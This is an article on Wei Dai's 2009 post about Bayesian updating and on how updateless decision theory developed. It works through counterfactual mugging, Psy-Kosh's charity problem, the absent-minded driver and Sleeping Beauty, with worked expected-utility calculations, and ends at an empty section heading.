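# Wei Dai's "Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?" and the development of updateless decision theory

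## Bayesian updating and the question Wei Dai asked in 2009

Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++ and proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, published the short post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* on 16 November 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality. In it, Dai asks why an agent that wants to act well should revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule before it chooses, and whether it always should. He starts from a set of axioms that the economist Ghirardato (2002) put forward in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*. An agent that satisfies all of them updates by Bayes' rule. According to the summary in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, however, certain problems violate one of the axioms, and for those Dai recommends updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent judges choices by the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

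### Beliefs, policies and plans

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it makes any observation. Take a town where rain falls on 20 days in every 100. The local forecaster predicts rain on 15 of the 20 wet days, and also, wrongly, on 10 of the 80 dry ones. A resident who has not yet heard the forecast gives rain a probability of 0.2. Bayes' rule supplies the probability after a forecast of rain:

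P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast) = 0.75 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.6

The calculation excludes the 75 days without such a forecast and rescales the rest, so 15 wet days out of 25 become a probability of 0.6. In Bayesian updating, as the term is used here, the agent also replaces its prior with the new probabilities and uses them to make choices.

To choose, the agent also needs utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers the resident's utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 4. Under the prior, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −0.8 and carrying it −1, so the resident leaves it. After a forecast of rain, the expected utility of leaving it drops to −2.4, so the resident takes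 it.

The resident could instead choose a policy the night before. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, so two forecasts and two actions give four policies. Under the prior, expected utility is −0.45 for carrying the umbrella only on a forecast of rain, −0.8 for never carrying it, −1 for always carrying it, and −1.35 for carrying it only when the forecaster does not predict rain. The first policy is ex ante optimal, meaning it has the highest expected utility as judged before any observation. It also prescribes exactly what the updating resident does in the morning. Because the two methods agree in cases like this one, the difference between them is easy to miss.

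A plan that looks best in advance can become unattractive halfway through. Suppose Ann wants her flat painted this week, and her neighbour wants help moving house next week. He will paint only if he believes she will help him move, and he is good at reading her face. Ann much prefers this swap to no deal. A week later, the flat will stay painted whatever she does, and, leaving aside friendship and reputation, she would rather stay home than carry boxes. Her tastes have not changed and she has learned nothing unexpected, but she is now comparing her options after receiving the benefit.

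Dynamic consistency requires that an agent who prefers a plan beforehand still prefers it when the time comes to carry it out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the most popular formulation in the literature: if an agent may choose a plan at the start, it may also choose the rest of that plan at any later point, once it has done the earlier parts. Ann violates this requirement, but economists do not usually blame such failures on Bayesian updating. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, describes dynamic consistency as compatible with expected utility and Bayesian updating, and as part of the basis of backward induction, which solves a series of choices by working back from the last one.

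An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining how it makes decisions, it would not want to replace its method. If Ann foresees what she will do on Saturday, so does the neighbour, and the flat stays unpainted. She can see that she would then be better off as a person who carries such plans through. She might leave a deposit with him as a guarantee, but Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, calls the need for such precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best" and takes it as a sign that the agent lacks reflective consistency.

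### How the question arose

Dai had been writing about related questions on mailing lists for years. In a message about two copies of one person who must each pick an option, Dai (2002) retracted an earlier argument because it had left out game theory. The copies were two separate deciders, and their decisions interacted even though they had the same preferences. Four years later, in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, Dai (2006) sketched an ideal decision procedure in five steps. The agent identifies the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself at this moment, finds the larger structures that contain it, and decides which of those it cares about. It then deduces what would follow from each option in each of those structures, and picks the option whose consequences, taken together, it likes best.

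The five steps don't require the agent to work out which structure is the real one. Dai argued that a difference between physical and mathematical existence, if there is one, would not affect the procedure. One reader, Brent Meeker, objected that the agent seemed to be both a mathematical structure and a chooser standing outside it. Dai replied that an agent inside the structure still has to decide, because it cannot deduce its decision in advance. If a method for predicting one's own decisions existed, someone could build an AI that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite. Dai later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT", according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, whose first version Issa Rice wrote. The "proto" seems right because the second step, read strictly, limits the agent to structures that contain it in its current state, including its observations, which is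 already a partial form of updating.

On 19 March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, posed the problem that made the question hard to avoid. In his *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a trustworthy and reliable predictor named Omega has tossed a coin. Omega asks the agent for money because the coin landed one way, and adds that if the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid out far more, but only to an agent who would hand over the money in the present case. A policy of paying looks excellent before the toss, but afterwards the agent can only lose by it. This is a purer form of Ann's problem, since Ann at least got her flat painted, whereas the agent here pays for a benefit that it knows it will never receive. The agent also can't use the usual solution of binding itself in advance, because it hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

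Nesov's idea had precedents. Commenters found that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had blogged in 2007 about a similar case from Joshua Von Korff, and Gary Drescher had argued in *Good and Real* (2006) for giving up a smaller sum in a comparable situation. On LessWrong, Nesov's version caused the controversy. The July 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* describes it as the biggest "hornet's nest" its writer had seen on the site. That same month, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and admitted that he had no good way to express this formally.

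Dai meanwhile reached the problem by examining self-locating uncertainty in a June post, *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009). Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several copies, places or times in a known world is one's own. Standard expected utility theory rests on the axiom of independence, which says that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds. The axiom is plausible when only one of the possibilities is actual, but with copies, both are. Dai imagined a person and a duplicate waking in identical rooms, each wanting at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works. One button delivers vaccine A, another delivers vaccine B, and a third gives A to the original and B to the duplicate. The third button is the sensible choice, yet "I receive vaccine A" has no utility of its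 own, because its value depends on what the other one receives.

Nesov answered in the comments that the problem extended to every kind of uncertainty, and that the agent should evaluate whole strategies and treat each action as part of the best strategy. This amounts to choosing a policy, though he did not call it that. Dai has since written that this exchange informed the theory that followed two months later.

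The remaining ingredient was Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", which hardly anyone had seen. He had been referring to it for some time, and some readers complained that people were discussing it as if it were available. He did not publish a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, until 19 August 2009, and the full paper followed in 2010. The theory was meant to improve on the two standard accounts: causal decision theory, which weighs what an action causes, and evidential decision theory, which weighs what it is evidence for. Its central advice is that an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs.

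Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second shows, even though no signal has passed between them and both starting states were already known. The two results are linked by a mathematical fact that the observer had not yet worked out. Uncertainty about something that follows from what one knows, but that one has not computed, is called logical uncertainty. An agent using timeless decision theory adds a node to its causal diagram for the unknown result of its own computation, and considers what would happen if that node took different values. An accurate prediction of the agent depends on the same node as the agent's action, so the agent can take the prediction into account. But the agent still updates on what it has seen, so it does not pay in counterfactual mugging.

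### The procedure of August 2009

Dai had "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he put together an alternative from ideas circulating on the site. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 13 August 2009) describes the version now called UDT1, though the name UDT came later.

The post puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string Y. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the problem is to find out what S should be.

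Dai first asks what follows, in pure mathematics, if S returns Y on input X. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue from there. If another program uses a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, the choice of Y also determines what happens in that program. This covers copies and accurate predictors without a special rule for them.

The designer gives S a list of world programs of the same kind, P1, P2, P3 and so on, representing the ways the physical universe might be, and a utility function U over their combined histories E1, E2, E3 and so on. In the simple case, where the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on events in another, U reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run, with the probabilities serving as the prior.

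On receiving X, the algorithm goes through the possible outputs. For each Y it consults what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the world programs would run if S returned Y on this input. The estimate takes the form of a probability distribution P_Y over combined histories. The algorithm then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

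The algorithm uses X to identify which calls to S it is deciding, and it leaves the weights on the world programs unchanged. It never concludes from X that some worlds are not the agent's own and deletes them. Some programs may never call S with X and may also be unaffected by what S outputs on X. The algorithm can ignore those programs because they contribute the same amount whichever Y it picks, but it doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

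The umbrella example shows why this usually makes no difference. When the forecast is rain, the choice affects the worlds where that forecast is followed by a wet day, which have weight 0.15, and those where it is followed by a dry day, which have weight 0.10. Leaving the umbrella at home contributes 0.15 × −4 = −0.60, and carrying it contributes 0.25 × −1 = −0.25. An updating agent divides both figures by 0.25, gets −2.4 and −1, and ranks the two options the same way.

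Dai made the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The output with the best average score over all possible orders of draws is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In the sample run, the first three answers are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8. A Bayesian would give the same numbers, and the algorithm arrives at them by choosing the answers that score best.

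Updating can change an agent's decision in counterfactual mugging. Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which one outcome of the coin leads to a direct call to S, and the other to a function that predicts what S would return on that call. An agent that updates on how the coin landed discards the second branch. UDT1 keeps it because the prediction there depends on the output it is about to choose. UDT1 pays if, according to its mathematical intuition, the link between output and prediction is strong enough.

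Dai acknowledged that two parts of the design were unfinished. Nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition, and even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was a "temporary placeholder". Nobody knew how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, either. The design also had a flaw that Dai had not yet noticed. UDT1 picks the best output for the input at hand, and Dai had assumed that this would also produce the best overall policy. UDT1.1 dropped that assumption in February 2010.

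Yudkowsky responded warmly, telling Dai that the post might have solved one of his open problems, with consequences he found "highly startling", and crediting the underlying problem to Drescher. Dai corrected him, saying that both counterfactual mugging and the solution of not updating were Nesov's, and that he had only understood the idea and restated it more clearly. Nesov remarked that he had been talking about the approach for months, and that it was ordinary expected utility maximisation applied to a whole strategy or to the agent's source code. Dai seems a little too modest, since his world programs and explicit procedure were a substantial addition. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* lists Dai and Nesov as co-inventors.

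In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai also proposed an alternative formulation in which the AI, given input X, returns whatever its creator would have entered for X in a giant table of outputs for every possible input. The table is a plan made in advance, so the AI's behavior depends on how its creator plans. Dai conjectured that a creator who followed causal decision theory would produce an AI that still defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does than if both do. An instruction to follow the best advance plan is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the planner works out a plan's consequences.

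## When updating gives the same choices as the best advance plan

Bayes' theorem relates some of an agent's prior probabilities to others. It holds whether or not the agent ever observes anything, so it doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should use when it acts. The best-known arguments for having probabilities at all don't determine this either. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a later post on updateless theories, classes them as the "statics" of belief. Cox's axioms require degrees of belief in related matters to be consistent with each other, and Dutch book arguments show that a bettor whose odds are inconsistent will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. An argument for updating needs a further premise that connects choices after an observation to choices before it.

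Economists usually take dynamic consistency as that premise. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call it "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". The standard answer to the title question of *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* is therefore a theorem about preferences, and Ghirardato proved a version of it in 2002. He assumes dynamic consistency, consequentialism and axioms in the style of the statistician Leonard Savage, and derives both expected utility and Bayes' rule from them. The proof derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them.

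### The two axioms

In Savage's framework a state s is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and an act f yields an outcome f(s) in each state. Write f ≽ g if the agent, before observing anything, likes f at least as much as g. Write f ≽_E g for the same ranking once the agent has learned that the true state lies in the set E. Dynamic consistency then reads:

If f(s) = g(s) for every s outside E, then f ≽ g exactly when f ≽_E g.

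Hanany and Klibanoff defend the condition about states outside E with the case of someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events. Once one of the events has happened, that person would rather have bet the whole budget on it, and an axiom that forbade this preference would be absurd. When two acts have the same outcomes outside E, the choice between them depends only on what happens inside E, so learning E gives no reason to reverse it.

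Consequentialism requires the agent to ignore what would have happened in states it has ruled out. Galanis splits this into two conditions:

If f(s) = g(s) for every s in E, then the agent is indifferent between f and g after learning E.

The ranking ≽_E is the same whichever act the agent chose beforehand.

He keeps the name "consequentialism" for the second condition and calls the first "conditional preference", though several other economists use "consequentialism" for the first.

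Together, dynamic consistency and consequentialism imply Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that the outcomes two acts share never affect the choice between them. This axiom lets expected utility add up contributions state by state. To see why it follows, suppose f and g differ only inside E, and the agent prefers f. Dynamic consistency implies that it still prefers f after learning E. Suppose we then replace the outcomes that f and g share outside E with any other shared outcomes. Consequentialism implies that the ranking after E stays the same, so dynamic consistency requires the ranking beforehand to stay the same too.

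Bayes' rule follows once the agent has a prior P and a utility function u. If two acts agree outside an event E, the agent ranks them beforehand by comparing the sum of P(s)u(f(s)) over the states s in E for each act f. Dividing by P(E) doesn't change the ranking, and it turns each weight P(s) into P(s|E). Any other posterior gives a different ranking for some pair of acts.

In the town with the unreliable forecaster, Bayes' rule gives rain a probability of 0.6 after a forecast of rain. A resident who moved only to 0.5 would still take the umbrella, which is the better choice at any probability of rain above 0.25. But suppose the resident is also offered a bet that is valid only if the forecast is rain, and that gains 4 units of utility on a wet day and loses 5 on a dry one. The night before, accepting has an expected utility of 0.15 × 4 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.1, so the resident plans to accept.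 In the morning, at a probability of 0.5, the expected utility is −0.5, so the resident declines. For any posterior other than 0.6, a bet of this kind with suitable stakes would make the resident's morning choice differ from the plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff proved that if an agent responds to each event by adopting a new probability measure, dynamic consistency requires that measure to be the one given by Bayes' rule. They had looked for a published version of this theorem and found only related results, such as Ghirardato's. Their theorem excludes events with a prior probability of zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined.

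### Choosing a plan one observation at a time

The same result is easier to see with policies. Let o(s) be the observation the agent makes in state s, and let π be a policy, so that π(o) is the action it prescribes after observation o. Suppose the payoff in each state depends only on the state and on the action taken after the observation made there. Then

EU(π) = Σ_s P(s) U(s, π(o(s))) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_s P(s|o) U(s, π(o))

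Each action π(o) appears in only one term of the outer sum, where P(o) is a positive constant. If the agent can combine any action after one observation with any action after another, it can choose the action for each observation separately. For each o, it picks the action with the highest expected utility under P(s|o). An updating agent does the same after observing o, so planning ahead doesn't increase expected utility.

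*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* applies this result to natural selection. An organism's policy links each signal from its environment to an action. Under the policy with the highest expected reproductive output, the organism responds to each signal with the action that has the highest expected output given that signal. It therefore behaves as if it held beliefs and conditioned them on evidence, whether or not it has any.

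The derivation fails if the payoff depends on the whole policy:

EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_s P(s|o) U(s, π)

In some problems, the action an agent takes after one observation can also affect payoffs in states where it observes something else. An agent that updates on its observation ignores those payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, using the prior probabilities instead is enough to account for them. In other problems, the payoff depends on the combination of actions taken after different observations, so an agent that chooses each action separately may miss the best plan even if it uses the prior probabilities.

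Arbital draws the same boundary. It treats a problem as fair to an updateless theory if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input it might receive. A problem is fair to a version of timeless decision theory that updates only if the payoff depends solely on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually received.

Two planners with the same prior and preferences can still disagree about whether a problem separates, because they may disagree about what depends on a choice. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory treats the decider as an uncaused cause and ignores causal links running into it. UDT rejects this and, according to the entry, considers consequences as evidential decision theory does. One planner may therefore treat a predictor's forecast as fixed, while the other treats it as a consequence of the policy.

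### The urn of August 2009

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives an example in which each choice can be optimized separately. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and an algorithm reports a probability q that the next ball drawn is red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, and it averages its score over the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the draws.

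Take its report after a first red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red. In 806,400 of these the second ball is red as well, and in 1,008,000 it is white. The report therefore adds

(806,400 × log₂ q + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − q)) / 3,628,800

to the average score. Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = 806,400/1,008,000 = 4/5, so q = 4/9. For the first draw the two counts are equal and the same calculation gives 1/2. The 1,814,400 orders that begin with white make no difference, because the algorithm never uses this report in them. Each order involves up to ten different reports, but the scores add up and each report counts only where its own history occurs, so the algorithm can optimise them separately.

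Dai's sample run ends with a total score of about −7.98. The best policy earns this total whatever the order of the draws, because the probabilities it assigns to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, the chance of any particular sequence of five reds and five whites. An agent that ignored the draws and reported 1/2 each time would score −10. The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because the agent responds to evidence as fully as a Bayesian does. Its reports depend on the draws so far, and only its weights on the possible worlds stay the same.

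Dai also suggested a crude substitute for the calculation. The algorithm could generate many random functions from histories to predictions and work out the average score it would get with each, looking for a good one. This needs no conditional probabilities, and with enough tries it should come close to the Bayesian answers. It is also a search over whole policies, which UDT1.1 made the official procedure six months later.

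### Which assumption an updateless agent gives up

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging sticks to the plan it preferred before the toss. It is naturally described as keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism, because it still counts what it would have received if the coin had landed the other way. If two policies have the same outcome given how the coin landed, the agent still prefers the one that would have done better had it landed the other way.

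The agent that updates and refuses to pay does not violate the formal axiom of dynamic consistency. The axiom applies only to acts that have the same outcomes on the other side of the coin, and paying and refusing have different outcomes there. The agent does violate the informal requirement, because it abandons a plan that it preferred beforehand. Under the formal axioms, it resembles the bettor who wishes the whole budget had gone on the winning event, except that the bettor has already placed the bets, while the agent can still decide whether to hand over the money.

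This suggests another diagnosis, that Savage's separation of acts from states fails before either axiom applies. Savage requires that states not depend on the agent's acts. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014), in *Dynamic Consistency and Expected Utility with State Ambiguity*, show what happens when someone ignores this requirement. Suppose a precaution lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the disaster it may prevent lowers it by 10. If the only states are "disaster" and "no disaster", taking the precaution yields −11 instead of −10 if there is a disaster, and −1 instead of 0 if there isn't. Skipping the precaution is better in both states, so by this reasoning nobody should ever take precautions.

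The remedy is to have each state specify what would happen both with and without the precaution, which makes four combinations. If the precaution prevents a disaster with probability 0.3 and never causes one, it saves 3 on average, enough to justify taking it. The same remedy works for predictors if each state specifies how the predictor would respond to each policy, and policies replace acts. Expected utility under the prior then applies as usual.

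However, an agent could accept the repair's richer states, condition on the coin and still refuse to pay. To pay, it must still care about states it has ruled out, so both diagnoses require giving up consequentialism. The second diagnosis does explain why the axiom seemed harmless. As long as an action affects outcomes only in states consistent with the observation, an agent that ignores the other states does just as well, judged by its prior.

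How plausible consequentialism seems also depends on whether one describes it as a rule about belief or about what to care about. An agent that sets the probability of ruled-out states to zero makes the same choices as one that keeps its prior and stops caring what happens in those states. Consequentialism is hard to deny as a rule about belief, since the coin really did land as it did, but much easier to reject as a rule about what to care about. Dai had touched on this ambiguity in October 2009, in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, which asks why expected utility maximisation approximates human decision making and, separately, why one should represent the underlying mathematical structure in that particular way.

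### Economists who drop consequentialism for another reason

Some economists had already given up consequentialism because of ambiguity, which is uncertainty in which the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Their reason doesn't involve predictors or copies. Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn based on a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on black than on red. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on red or yellow than on black or yellow, because they know that exactly 80 balls are red or yellow. No single prior fits both preferences, since the first requires black to be more probable than red and the second requires the reverse.

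Now suppose someone draws a ball and reveals whether it is yellow before the agent picks black or red. If it isn't yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both versions of the bet. Under consequentialism, the agent must therefore pick the same color in both, which goes against at least one of the original preferences.

Hanany and Klibanoff model such an agent with a set of priors, and the agent judges each bet by the least favourable prior. In their example, black has a probability of 1/3 and red has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. If the agent updates every prior on "not yellow", the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7 and that of red from 3/7 to 5/9. Black's lowest probability, 4/9, is higher than red's, 3/7, so the agent picks black. It does so even when both bets also win on yellow, although in that case it had planned to pick red.

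Their solution is to apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. When yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps the priors whose updated probability of black is between 1/2 and 4/7. When yellow pays, it keeps those between 4/9 and 1/2. A posterior of exactly 1/2 would work in both cases if these bets were the only options. But if the agent could also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red, that posterior would make it choose the hedge, which was not the best choice beforehand. So after learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent must hold different beliefs depending on what yellow would have paid. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends dynamically consistent updating to wider classes of preferences, and for one of them it identifies a unique rule within a large family of reweightings of Bayes' rule.

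An agent that keeps consequentialism instead can prefer not to receive information. In the version where yellow also wins, an agent that expects no news bets on red and yellow, with a worst-case winning probability of 2/3. If it will learn whether the ball is yellow, and updates every prior, it ends up betting on black and yellow, whose worst-case probability before the news is 7/12, so it would rather not be told. Galanis proves that information always has non-negative value for an agent exactly when one half of dynamic consistency holds, which requires that the agent already preferred before learning E whatever it prefers afterward.

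Billot and Vergopoulos try to keep both expected utility and dynamic consistency by changing the states again. They allow states in which more than one observation is possible, so an agent who hears "not yellow" may still treat yellow as possible and take its payoff into account. But nobody can observe such states, and choices alone can't show whether an agent really reasons using them.

These agents and Dai's both let ruled-out states affect their choices, but for different reasons. In Ellsberg's urn, each payoff depends only on the ball and the bet, and ruled-out states matter because the agent considers the worst case over many priors. An agent with a single prior would have no conflict there between its plan and its later choice. In counterfactual mugging, the conflict remains even though the agent has a single prior, with probability 1/2 for each side of the coin, because its answer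 on one side determines what it receives on the other.

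## Copies, mirrored choices and predictors: where updating fails

A plan made in advance can conflict with a choice made after updating, even without a predictor. A fair coin and a few people who reason alike are enough. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised such a case, and the 2010 post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* presented it to readers as a problem to solve. One commenter liked that it causes the same confusion as puzzles about copied people "without recourse to memory erasing drugs or teleporters".

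### Ten people and one coin

Ten people who want to help African children go to separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the organiser gives a charity $1,000 on tails but $100 on heads. If they all say nay, the charity gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

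Before the toss, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550 and a plan to say nay is worth $700, so the group should agree on nay. Now Ben, one of the ten, hears that he is a decider. He had a 0.9 chance of hearing this on tails and a 0.1 chance on heads, so Bayes' rule raises his probability of tails to 0.9. If he assumes that the other deciders will answer as he does, yea seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than nay's $700. But every decider gets this result, however the coin landed, so a group that acts on it says yea every time and raises $550 on average instead of $700.

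Under the post's rules, replying that UDT picks nay did not count as an answer. The task was to find the error in the $910. The probability of 0.9 is correct, as a commenter's variant shows. Suppose each decider holds a rock, and an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random and then makes the decision alone. Yea is worth $910 if there is a rock behind the door and only $190 if there isn't. An outsider who says yea on finding a rock and nay otherwise raises $805 on average, more than the $700 from always saying nay. This outsider makes the same update as Ben but benefits from it, because the outsider can also say nay when the evidence points to heads, whereas in the original problem the people with that evidence have no vote.

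Ben mistakenly credits himself with the whole donation when eight others are doing the same. Another commenter divided the money among the deciders, which makes yea worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to each, and nay $140. Multiplying these values by five, the average number of deciders, gives back $550 and $700.

Ben could also treat the others' answers as fixed. If the others will say nay, a lone yea yields nothing on tails and $100 on heads, an average of $10, so he says nay. If they will say yea, a lone nay yields $70 on average and joining them yields $910, so he says yea. An updating decider who reasons like this will keep to whichever plan the group has, good or bad.

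### The absent-minded driver

One person can also make mirrored choices at different times. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar planning his way home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

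If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give him 1, and always exiting 0.

Later he reaches an exit. Under his plan, three trips produce on average three visits to the first exit and two to the second, so he gives the first a probability of 3/5. He then reconsiders p for the whole journey:

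3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The best value is now p = 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. Yet a driver who switches to 1/3 at both exits averages only 1. He repeats Ben's mistake by giving double weight in his beliefs to a trip that reaches both exits, because he visits two exits on it, and also letting p settle what he does at both.

Economists proposed several ways out. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At an exit, they argue, the driver "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He should therefore keep the other choice fixed at 2/3 and vary only the present one. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and exiting 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. With his updated beliefs,

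continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. No other plan has this property, because he would now prefer to continue if he had expected to do so with a probability below 2/3, and to exit if the probability were higher. This driver has updated on reaching an exit just as much as the one who switches to 1/3, and differs only in what he thinks his present choice controls.

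Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded. They asked why the driver should treat a change of mind at one exit as a one-off that is no evidence of what he does at the other, where his circumstances are identical. They also thought the paradox was strongest when the driver cannot randomise, and the solution does fail in that case. The best plan is then to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. A driver following that plan thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting has an expected payoff of 2 if his choice at the other exit stays fixed. But if he expects to exit, he must be at the first exit, where he would rather continue. Neither choice is stable once he is on the road, although he can easily find the best plan while still at the bar.

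Another proposal, which Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Barton Lipman, lets the driver revise his whole policy but requires his beliefs to fit the revision. He then exits with probability 5/9. This is at least consistent, but its expected payoff under the prior is about 1.19, less than the 4/3 of his original policy.

Even a driver who sticks to the plan values the journey differently after updating. In the bar he values it at 4/3, but at any exit he values it at 1.6, although he always knew he would reach one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip before it starts but would refuse the same offer on the road. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that his valuation changes, but argues that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the strategy.

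### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The same accounting problem appears in Sleeping Beauty, the standard puzzle about self-locating uncertainty. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" say 1/3, because on average one in three awakenings follows heads.

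Suppose she can accept or refuse a bet at every awakening. Bet A wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and bet B wins $30 on heads and loses $10 on tails. On tails she faces the bet twice. She counts only the current bet if she follows causal decision theory, but counts both if she follows evidential decision theory, because her answer today is evidence of her answer on the other day.

| How Beauty evaluates the bet | Bet A | Bet B |
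|---|---|---|
| Plan made on Sunday | −$2.50 | +$5.00 |
| Thirder, causal | −$1.67 | +$3.33 |
| Halfer, evidential | −$2.50 | +$5.00 |
| Halfer, causal | +$2.50 | +$10.00 |
| Thirder, evidential | −$8.33 | −$3.33 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse A and accept B, as the Sunday plan requires. Each counts the second awakening once, the thirder in her beliefs and the halfer in what she takes her choice to affect. The causal halfer never counts it, so she accepts A. The evidential thirder counts it twice, so she refuses B. Ben and the driver who switches to 1/3 make the evidential thirder's error.

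The causal halfer's error can guarantee that she loses money. Suppose that on Sunday she also accepts a bet that wins $18 on tails and loses $17 on heads, which looks slightly favourable. If she then takes bet A whenever she wakes, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used a pair of bets like these to argue against halfers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position. It accepts that such bets guarantee a loss for a halfer who follows causal decision theory, but argues that the fault need not lie in her probabilities.

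General results lie behind the table. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a thirder who follows causal theory maximises her ex ante payoff when the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. The driver's payoffs don't, since whether he reaches the second exit depends on what he did at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a weaker result for such cases. If the agent can randomise and reconsiders one action at a time, he never has a reason to change the best plan, but he may have no reason to change a worse one either. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares causal theory plus thirding with evidential theory plus a form of halfing. The two pairings have the same stable strategies in every game where the agent never meets the same situation twice in one run.

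It is therefore hard to infer an agent's beliefs from its bets. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. His theory, which he presents as a version of UDT, uses an outsider's probability for each coin result, the agent's preferences and the fact that its copies decide alike. He also shows that the preferences must be specified more carefully than usual, because a Beauty who would not give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday may bet differently from one who cares about both days equally.

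Psy-Kosh's problem is harder than Sleeping Beauty for an evidential theorist who updates. Ben has learned an ordinary fact about himself, without being copied or drugged, so it would be strange to keep his probability of tails at 1/2 just to reach the right decision. If he updates and also treats his answer as evidence of the others' answers, he says yea.

### The simulated agent

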